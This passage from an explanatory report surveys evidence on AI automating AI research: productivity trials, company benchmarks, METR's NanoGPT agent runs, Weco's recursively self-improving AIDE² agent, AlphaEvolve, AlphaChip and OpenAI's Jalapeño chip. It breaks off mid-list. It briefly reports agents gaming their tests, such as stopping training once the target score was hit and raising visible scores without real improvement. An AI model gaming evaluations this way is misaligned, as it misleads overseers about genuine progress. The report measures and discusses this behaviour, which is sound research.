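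Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long, partly because it uses half the compute, which would otherwise go to research. The delay also depends on how long training runs are when AI takes over. The 20 per cent estimate assumes they are already short because companies gradually shortened them as progress sped up. The simulations with 100-day runs fit a sudden takeover for which nobody has prepared. Progress still accelerates in all of these simulations.

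Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably by about 2027, because beyond that a company could get a better model by starting later, with better chips and algorithms. The same reasoning favours shorter runs if progress speeds up, since a model that takes nine months to train would be out of date before it was finished. The past trend is therefore consistent with Forethought's expectation that companies would shorten their runs, but it includes no example of them doing so.

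### What researchers have measured

Researchers have used company data to estimate how only one of these limits, experimental compute, affects research, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The split of compute between experiments and final training is better established, but only for three companies. Researchers have also measured how long training runs last, but estimates of how much they would delay a software loop come from models. Small experiments support the claim about data's role in past progress, while the claims about a human ceiling and a paradigm tax rest on argument alone. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how many AI researchers can usefully work at once.

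A company could get better measurements by giving its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If a manager expected a gain of 10 per cent from the researchers alone, 15 per cent from the compute alone and 80 per cent from both together, researchers and compute would be poor substitutes for each other.

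Trammell proposes giving AI teams of different sizes the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Because every team would start from the same point, the comparison would separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Running the experiment again with better coordination tools would show how quickly that threshold can rise.

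## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

In a controlled test, people or AI systems work on a task under fixed rules, and researchers compare the results. This avoids much of the guesswork in the historical estimates. But the tasks that are easiest to score may not be the ones that hold back AI research.

### Software developers with and without AI

The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied ordinary software work by 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their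 time by 20 per cent.

That trial used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about current AI. But the participants misjudged how the tools affected their speed, which is still a reason to be cautious about estimates that staff at AI companies give of their own speed-up.

METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

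By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that each take 9 hours with AI and 10 without. AI saves 37 per cent of the time on all ten tasks, but only 10 per cent on the eight that the developer submits.

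METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably led more people to refuse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the data suggest, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as no longer reliable. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), could not include the tasks that developers never submitted. It estimated a speed-up of 20 per cent under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, compared with about 6 per cent in the data as a whole.

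### Tests with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

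The improvement between models is large and took less than a year. But Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that engineers have tuned for years would leave much less room for improvement. The comparison with people also stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show what a person could achieve in a month.

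OpenAI combines several kinds of research work in one internal score, the Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for the company's July 2026 models, including the flagship, Sol, and a cheaper model, Terra.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Writing kernels | 29.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% |
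| Speeding up the training of NanoGPT | 2.65% | 9.69% | 14.5% |
| Improving another model after its main training | 38.8% | 50.3% | 51.5% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 57.9% | 56.3% |

Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on every test, but Terra beat Sol on two of the four. Sol's four scores average 47 per cent, so the index must weight them unequally or include something else. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so 57.9 per cent is not a pass rate or a measure of how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the new models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

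### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tested work in which the AI had to choose its own experiments. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

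The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents and the human researchers didn't put in equal effort, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

To test judgement in everyday research, Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model from November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

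These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 per cent of those comparisons. At these rates, a model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers were choosing badly about two thirds of the time. The test therefore shows that models are getting better at suggesting a next step when a researcher has chosen badly, but not that they generally choose better than researchers. A judge that is a Claude model might also prefer the kind of step that Claude suggests.

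### Spending on agents and on people

Since May 2024, people have been improving the training code for NanoGPT in a public contest to train the model to a set level of performance on eight chips in the shortest time. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to a person and an AI agent together. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, although one agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. Many recent human records are no deeper, and the list leaves out failed attempts, so these four records can't show whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

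In July, METR (2026) compared what progress costs when people work without agents and when agents work without people. Two of the most successful contestants estimated how long some of their records had taken, including failed attempts, and an AI model estimated the effort behind the others. METR concluded that a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then ran agents based on six models, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each five-day run.

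Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent can appear to make progress when it hasn't. When METR timed the programs again, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 per cent more efficient and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent.

METR summarises each run with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent gets further than the person only on smaller budgets. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. People have put roughly $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it so far.

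The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the score reached it.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The agents also spent their money inefficiently. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each agent 32 chips to use continuously. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Record 78 also already included some improvements that AI had found,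 which left fewer for the agents to find.

### Why automated gains may run out early

An AI model made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast, while the best agents in METR's study gained about 1 per cent on code that people had been improving for two years. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of difference. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach every apple.

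In this example with invented numbers, a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach only the lowest 40. Each $100 spent on the robot gets half of the low apples that are left, and each $100 spent on the person gets a tenth of all the apples that are left.

| Spending | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 10 |
| $200 | 30 | 19 |
| $400 | 38 | 34 |
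| $800 | 40 | 57 |
| $1,600 | 40 | 81 |

The robot and the person pick the same number of apples when about $460 is spent on either, and this amount is the robot's expenditure horizon. A second robot would add little, because the first has picked most of the apples that either could reach. An agent may therefore do as much as one person does in a week, while two agents do much less than two people. The tree's owner should spend $200 on the robot and then switch to the person, because the next $100 would bring in five apples with the robot and seven with the person.

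In this growth model, a new AI model quickly finds the improvements that have just come within reach, and then progress returns to the human pace. In most other growth models, better AI speeds up research permanently. If companies release new AI models often enough, the series of jumps could still look like smooth progress. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in early 2026, agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to well-studied problems.

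The gains can also sustain themselves in this model if the apples from one harvest make the next robot taller. If an extra centimetre of reach brings in enough apples to make the next robot more than a centimetre taller, each generation improves by more than the last. Whether this happens depends on how many apples hang at that height. Cunningham and Shetty expect more low apples in prompts and the software around a finished model than in pretraining.

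METR's runs only partly fit the model. Gains slowed as the agents spent more, but with newer AI models, each doubling of spending still added a roughly similar gain, up to thousands of dollars. The model also leaves out two effects that could keep agents useful for longer: people's discoveries may open up new improvements for agents to find, and people may work faster with AI.

### Agents that improve agents

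For the software loop, the most important test is whether an improved system is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement, because an AI that can speed up a program does not necessarily get better at improving AI. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement in similar terms. To run the test, researchers would have the old and new versions each improve the same program on the same budget, and repeat this often enough to rule out luck.

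In July 2026, the company Weco AI announced a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An inner agent gets a fixed budget to improve programs, such as ones that train a model or solve a scheduling-style puzzle. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and scores and proposes a rewrite. If the rewritten agent does better on hidden data, it replaces the old one. The language models behind both agents stay the same, and only the surrounding code changes, such as the rules for deciding which attempt to develop further and what to remember.

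In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best score. That score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that the outer agent had never used to select rewrites, including one in weather forecasting.

The inner agent also cheated less. On separate tasks, the rate at which it raised its visible score without really improving the program fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. (The newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that Weco first announced a fall from 63 to 34 per cent.) The hidden data probably helped, because a trick that raised only the visible score would not get a rewrite accepted.

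During the run, however, the human-built agent proposed every rewrite. That agent did not improve along with the inner agent, so there was no reason for the improvements to come faster. They came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

Srikanth and colleagues then put one of the improved agents in the outer role. It also produced rewrites that passed the hidden tests, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did better than the human-built agent, and more runs would have cost too much. The original experiment had produced seven successful rewrites, but two repeat runs produced only two and four, so one agent could easily beat another by luck.

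In an earlier experiment called STOP, a program designed to improve other programs worked on its own code. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4, but fell when it used weaker models. Repeated self-editing may therefore help only when the underlying model is capable enough. Even with GPT-4, though, the program changed only its own code and not the underlying model.

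Rewriting an agent's code may also be a poor use of computing power. *Dalek* cites a comparison with equal budgets in which automatic rewriting did not consistently beat letting an agent use more computation on the task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) attributes much of the progress in this field to better engineering rather than to recursive improvement.

Researchers could also be selecting the wrong agents, since the highest-scoring agent may not produce the best successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a measure that instead rates an agent by the performance of all the later versions descended from it.

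In September 2026, Huxiu still found too little public evidence that any system had become better at improving itself. Even clear evidence of this would not show that progress was accelerating, because Burtsev's reproduction number could still be below 1.

### Experiments inside AI companies

AI companies could run more informative experiments than outsiders, because they have the researchers, the chips and the newest models. METR suggests several changes to its own trial that would also work inside a company. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same task, or having each person use AI for either everything or nothing, would stop participants from holding tasks back. But the all-or-nothing design would give people more reason to refuse to take part and would need more participants to detect the same effect.

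A company could measure how much a new model raises researchers' productivity by giving it to a random half of its researchers and leaving the other half with the previous model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. If the new model scored five points higher than the previous one, the researchers using it would have to be about twice as productive as the others to meet that threshold (1.15^5 ≈ 2).

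Productivity here has to mean progress in algorithms, which is harder to measure than working time. If the company also randomly assigned teams different amounts of compute for experiments, it could test whether teams with the better model made faster progress only when they had more chips.

METR would also like to see an experiment that compares people with and without AI on a problem like NanoGPT, which has a clear score and a known rate of past human progress. The experiment could show whether a person and an agent achieve more together than either does alone. METR expects that they will if people use AI sensibly, but the 2025 trial suggests that they can achieve less.

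Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish figures they could collect without an experiment, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced and how much they spend running AI for research. No public data exist on what share of research budgets goes to running AI. Toner and colleagues agree that existing benchmarks are not enough to track the automation of AI research. But they warn that better data may not settle the dispute, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same results differently.

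Small tests can mislead, so researchers have also proposed repeating them at larger scales to see how many of the gains remain. A full-scale test would take as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

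## Algorithms and chips that AI has already improved

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini, the company's main family of language models, by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model had helped to speed up the training of its successors. Google also used AlphaEvolve's improvements in its data centres and in the design of a chip. These gains come from systems in daily use rather than controlled tests, but companies decide which gains to publish.

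### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that imitates evolution. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that gives every new version a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and writes a change to the code.
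3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program on a series of tests. The easy tests come first, so that bad versions drop out before they use much compute.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

In 2025, the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one can use.

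The method can work even if most of the language model's suggestions are bad, because the tests remove them. But it works only when a computer can score the suggestions, so Novikov and colleagues leave out any task that needs manual experiments.

The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests in which parts of the system were removed one at a time to see which mattered. On a matrix multiplication problem, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when it could use only a small language model. This supports one link in the software loop, from better models to better algorithms, but a comparison on one problem can't show how strong the link is.

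### Improvements that Google put to use

Google's scheduling software, Borg, decides which machine in a data centre gets each job. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no job can use the idle half. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for choosing machines. Let *c* be the processing power a job needs as a fraction of what a machine has free, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score:

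score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Borg assigns the job to the first machine, which leaves the second free for a job that needs more memory.

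AlphaEvolve tested its formulas in a simulation based on past workloads. Google checked the best one on newer data and then introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It had already been in use for more than a year when the technical paper came out, according to Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

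The gain in Gemini's training came from a kernel that multiplies large matrices. The chip must split each matrix into tiles. With small tiles, it spends too much time moving data, but large ones may not fit into its fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve developed new rules using half of the shapes that occur in practice, and Google tested them on the other half. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened training by 1 per cent.

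AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in a transformer, by 32 per cent. The kernel was part of a model already in use, so the speedup made the model cheaper to run but did not affect its training.

AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that converts circuit descriptions into logic gates independently made the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have been about as good without AlphaEvolve.

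Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

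Google has also made the system available to other companies, with a limited release in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and general availability in July 2026. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain for Gemini was only 1 per cent, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned their code much more thoroughly.

### Gains measured in days of progress

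These improvements are easier to compare on a common scale. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a change that multiplies efficiency by *g* is worth

365 × ln(g) ÷ ln(3) days of progress

Making training 1 per cent shorter multiplies efficiency by 1 ÷ 0.99, which is worth 3.3 days.

| Improvement | Gain | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | 2.3 |
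| Gemini training | 1% less time | 3.3 |
| Matrix kernel, if all of training had sped up as much | 23% faster | 69 |

The last row shows that speeding up one part of training can have a much smaller effect on the total time. A 23 per cent speed-up of the kernel shortens training by only 1 per cent if the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of the total time. Even if the kernel took no time at all, training would be about 5 per cent, or 18 days, shorter.

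Tripling efficiency in a year would take about 109 successive cuts of 1 per cent, or roughly two a week. The number of days of progress each cut represents also depends on how fast efficiency is growing, which is uncertain. A 1 per cent cut equals 1.6 days of progress if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and 4.9 days if it grows 2.1-fold.

This kind of saving puts a company a few days ahead once but does not speed up later progress. The time that engineers save could speed it up if they spend it on other improvements. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning the kernel from several months to days, although Google DeepMind's announcement gives the original figure as weeks.

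### Chip layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

AI has helped with chips' circuit design and layout. In circuit design, engineers use a language such as Verilog to describe what each part of a chip does at every tick of its clock, and software turns the description into logic gates. In layout, they decide where to put the gates and the larger blocks of memory, and how to connect them. Shorter wires carry signals faster and use less power, but blocks placed too close together leave no room for the wires. Engineers judge the result by its power use, performance and area (PPA).

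Google's AlphaChip does one step of chip layout, placing memory blocks and other large components. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). AlphaChip first trains on other chip designs. It places the blocks on a grid one by one, then receives a reward that is higher when the wires are shorter and the layout is less crowded. The paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who needed months.

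Other researchers doubted that Google's method was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that commercial software and simulated annealing often did better on their test designs. Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it can find a better one later. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued that outsiders could not reproduce the original results because Google had kept the TPU designs secret.

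In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had left out the practice stage, used much less compute and stopped training too early. The test designs also used older manufacturing technology than a modern TPU. *Nature* had attached a warning to the original AlphaChip paper in 2023, but removed it in 2024 after an investigation and published an addendum. Google reported that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU. In the latest, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers.

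Both sides could be right about their own results. AlphaChip may beat Google's engineers even if the best conventional software would beat them too. The San Diego tests are weak evidence about a fully trained AlphaChip, and outsiders can't check Google's figures for its own chips. To settle the question, someone would have to run a fully trained AlphaChip and the best competing software on the same modern design and publish everything. Only the difference between the two results would count as AlphaChip's contribution to the chip technology loop.

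### What companies disclosed in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip, developed with the chip company Broadcom. The project took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that this was half the usual time. OpenAI credits its own models, Broadcom's expertise, and close cooperation between software and hardware engineers, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

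OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI models helped engineers explore different designs, shortened each round of designing, measuring and checking, and improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. OpenAI said that AI made the circuits for multiplying matrices 10 per cent smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8 per cent smaller, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

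If OpenAI filled the freed space with more matrix circuits, and nothing else limited the chip, the chip could do about 11 per cent more calculations, which would be worth 35 days of progress. Memory and power also limit a chip, so the real gain should be smaller. Here too, a large improvement to one part may bring a smaller gain to the whole system. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) mentions a 56 per cent improvement in one multiplication circuit, but the figure comes from notes typed during a conference talk and may not be exact.

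In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems used for comparison. This gain would be worth between 135 and 213 days, but it reflects the whole project, not just AI's part in it. Much of the advantage comes from an architecture that moves less data around the chip. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Jalapeño uses newer memory than those Nvidia chips and its real competitor will be Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. In their own comparison with early Rubin results, Jalapeño still did more work per watt, but the two were about equal on cost.

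Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the chip for training models. The chip can still help research by running AI agents, or by taking over work from chips that can train models.

AI models also write software for Jalapeño. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers and its coding agent, Codex, got three models that the company had not originally planned to support running well on it. In selected parts of one of these models, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. The whole model would speed up by less, but OpenAI can use such kernels on chips it already has.

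In November, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which extends this work to other companies' hardware. It covers both a collaboration with the chip company AMD and tests on processor cores that use RISC-V, an open standard. In one of these tests, a model had to design a core from a specification instead of improving an existing one.

In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the collaboration compressed a year of development into less than five months. PPA combines power, performance and area, so part of the 14 per cent gain may be a smaller and cheaper chip. If the entire gain were extra calculations for the same electricity, it would be worth about 44 days.

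### From a finished design to a working data centre

Google could copy AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula to all its data centres as soon as the formula had passed its tests. A new chip takes longer to deploy because a factory has to build up its circuits layer by layer over several months. Engineers test the first samples and often correct the design before the factory makes the chip in large numbers. Data centres also need the electricity, cooling and network equipment to run it.

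The published dates for Jalapeño show how long this can take even in a fast project.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First hires and early design work | mid-2024 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Samples run AI models in the laboratory | first half of 2026 |
| Factory makes a corrected version | August 2026 |
| First use in data centres | planned for the end of 2026 |
| Most of the production | expected in late 2027 |

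Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI doesn't expect large volumes of the chip until 2027. The corrected version should do about 25 per cent more work per watt than the first samples, but it has to be manufactured separately.

The period from the first hires to large deliveries is about 41 months, and the nine months of design that OpenAI advertises make up less than a quarter of it. If the design would have taken 18 months without AI, the whole process would have taken about 50 months, so AI shortened it by 18 per cent. If AI could do the same design work in a day, the process would still take about 32 months.

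AI may shorten some of the other stages too. Substrate, a company that works on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster. AI can also write much of a new chip's software before the chip arrives. The manufacturing itself is harder to speed up, as is building a power connection.

The delay greatly limits feedback. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2, lengthening each cycle from 6 months to 41 months cuts the maximum yearly growth of a small lead from 44 per cent to about 5 per cent. The AI models that helped design Jalapeño in 2025 will be about two years old when most of the chips arrive, and by then newer models will be working on later designs. OpenAI is already developing a second generation of the chip and has begun work on a third. Overlapping projects bring improvements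 more often, but each improvement still takes years to go from design to use.

### Successes and the average return

These cases show that AI can improve the systems it runs on, but not how much improvement a company gets on average for a given amount of AI research effort. Suppose a company starts 100 projects like Google's and publishes the best four, each with a gain of 1 per cent. The average gain is 0.04 per cent if the other 96 achieve nothing, but 0.52 per cent, or 13 times as much, if they achieve half a per cent each. Outsiders would read the same four success stories either way. Toner and colleagues note that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies may also keep their most valuable improvements secret, so the published cases could understate the total gain even if they overstate the average.

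Reports of these improvements also usually omit the compute and human work they required. Google has not published how much compute AlphaEvolve used to find its improvements, or how long people spent preparing the problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to specify mathematics problems so that AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A report that mentions only the final search would make the result look much easier to achieve than it was.

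Researchers also can't estimate r from a single success, because it gives them the size of one gain but not the growth rate of research effort. A single success doesn't show whether the next improvement will be harder to find, either.

Some projects report their failures. Weco, for example, counted the unsuccessful rewrites in its AIDE² experiment. Novikov and colleagues report AlphaEvolve's results on all of a set of more than 50 mathematics problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. They give no such success rate for Google's infrastructure, but describe four problems and report an improvement in each.

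## What staff report and what activity counts show

Most of the work AI does inside AI companies never leads to a published success like AlphaEvolve's. Staff ask it to fix a bug, start an experiment or watch a training run, often many times a day. Companies can count this activity and ask staff how much AI helps, which covers far more of the work than a few selected cases. It is harder to use these counts and opinions to estimate researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it.

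### Code and opinions at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. Before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80 per cent a conservative figure because its records miss some of Claude's code and people didn't write all of the rest by hand.

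The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

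In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduces a measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI rather than by people. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic.

That figure is a share of the work, not an increase in speed. If Claude had taken over 26 per cent of what people used to do, without taking any of their time, they could finish the same total work 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent time checking Claude's part, or if some of that part was work nobody would otherwise have done. It would be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74 per cent.

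### Agents at OpenAI

The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. It must have started below 1 per cent, since it can't exceed 100. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds that the value of the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, grew at a similar pace. A year of doubling every month would multiply usage by about 4,000, so the trend can't last long.

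In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

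If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would in effect have 4.1 times as many researchers. With a crowding exponent λ of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, research would go 2.3 times as fast (4.1^0.6). If an agent's day were worth only a tenth of a person's, research would go about 18 per cent faster. The count of agent-days doesn't measure how much each day is worth, and high-level planning still made up only a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

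Success rates are more informative. From January to July, agents improved at the tasks researchers gave them, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may have removed much of the research where judgement matters most. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports newer figures from November. Agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

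OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company had more chips by then, so AI may not be the cause of the increase. Chips were in demand. When new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model that month, the computing power used for one type of Astra training fell by 59 per cent within a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

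The most convincing of OpenAI's figures may be the fall in researchers' requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. It is easy to produce more code than anyone needs, but researchers have little reason to stop asking for help unless they get it elsewhere. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic, and one support team has stopped holding office hours.

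OpenAI has also reported that 98 per cent of its employees use its coding agent, Codex, up from about 40 per cent in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots*. These figures show how widely staff use Codex but little about how much faster they work, and they come from the company that sells it.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

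In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research. The simplest version of the argument has four steps.

1. Before AI, researchers spent about half their time on coding.
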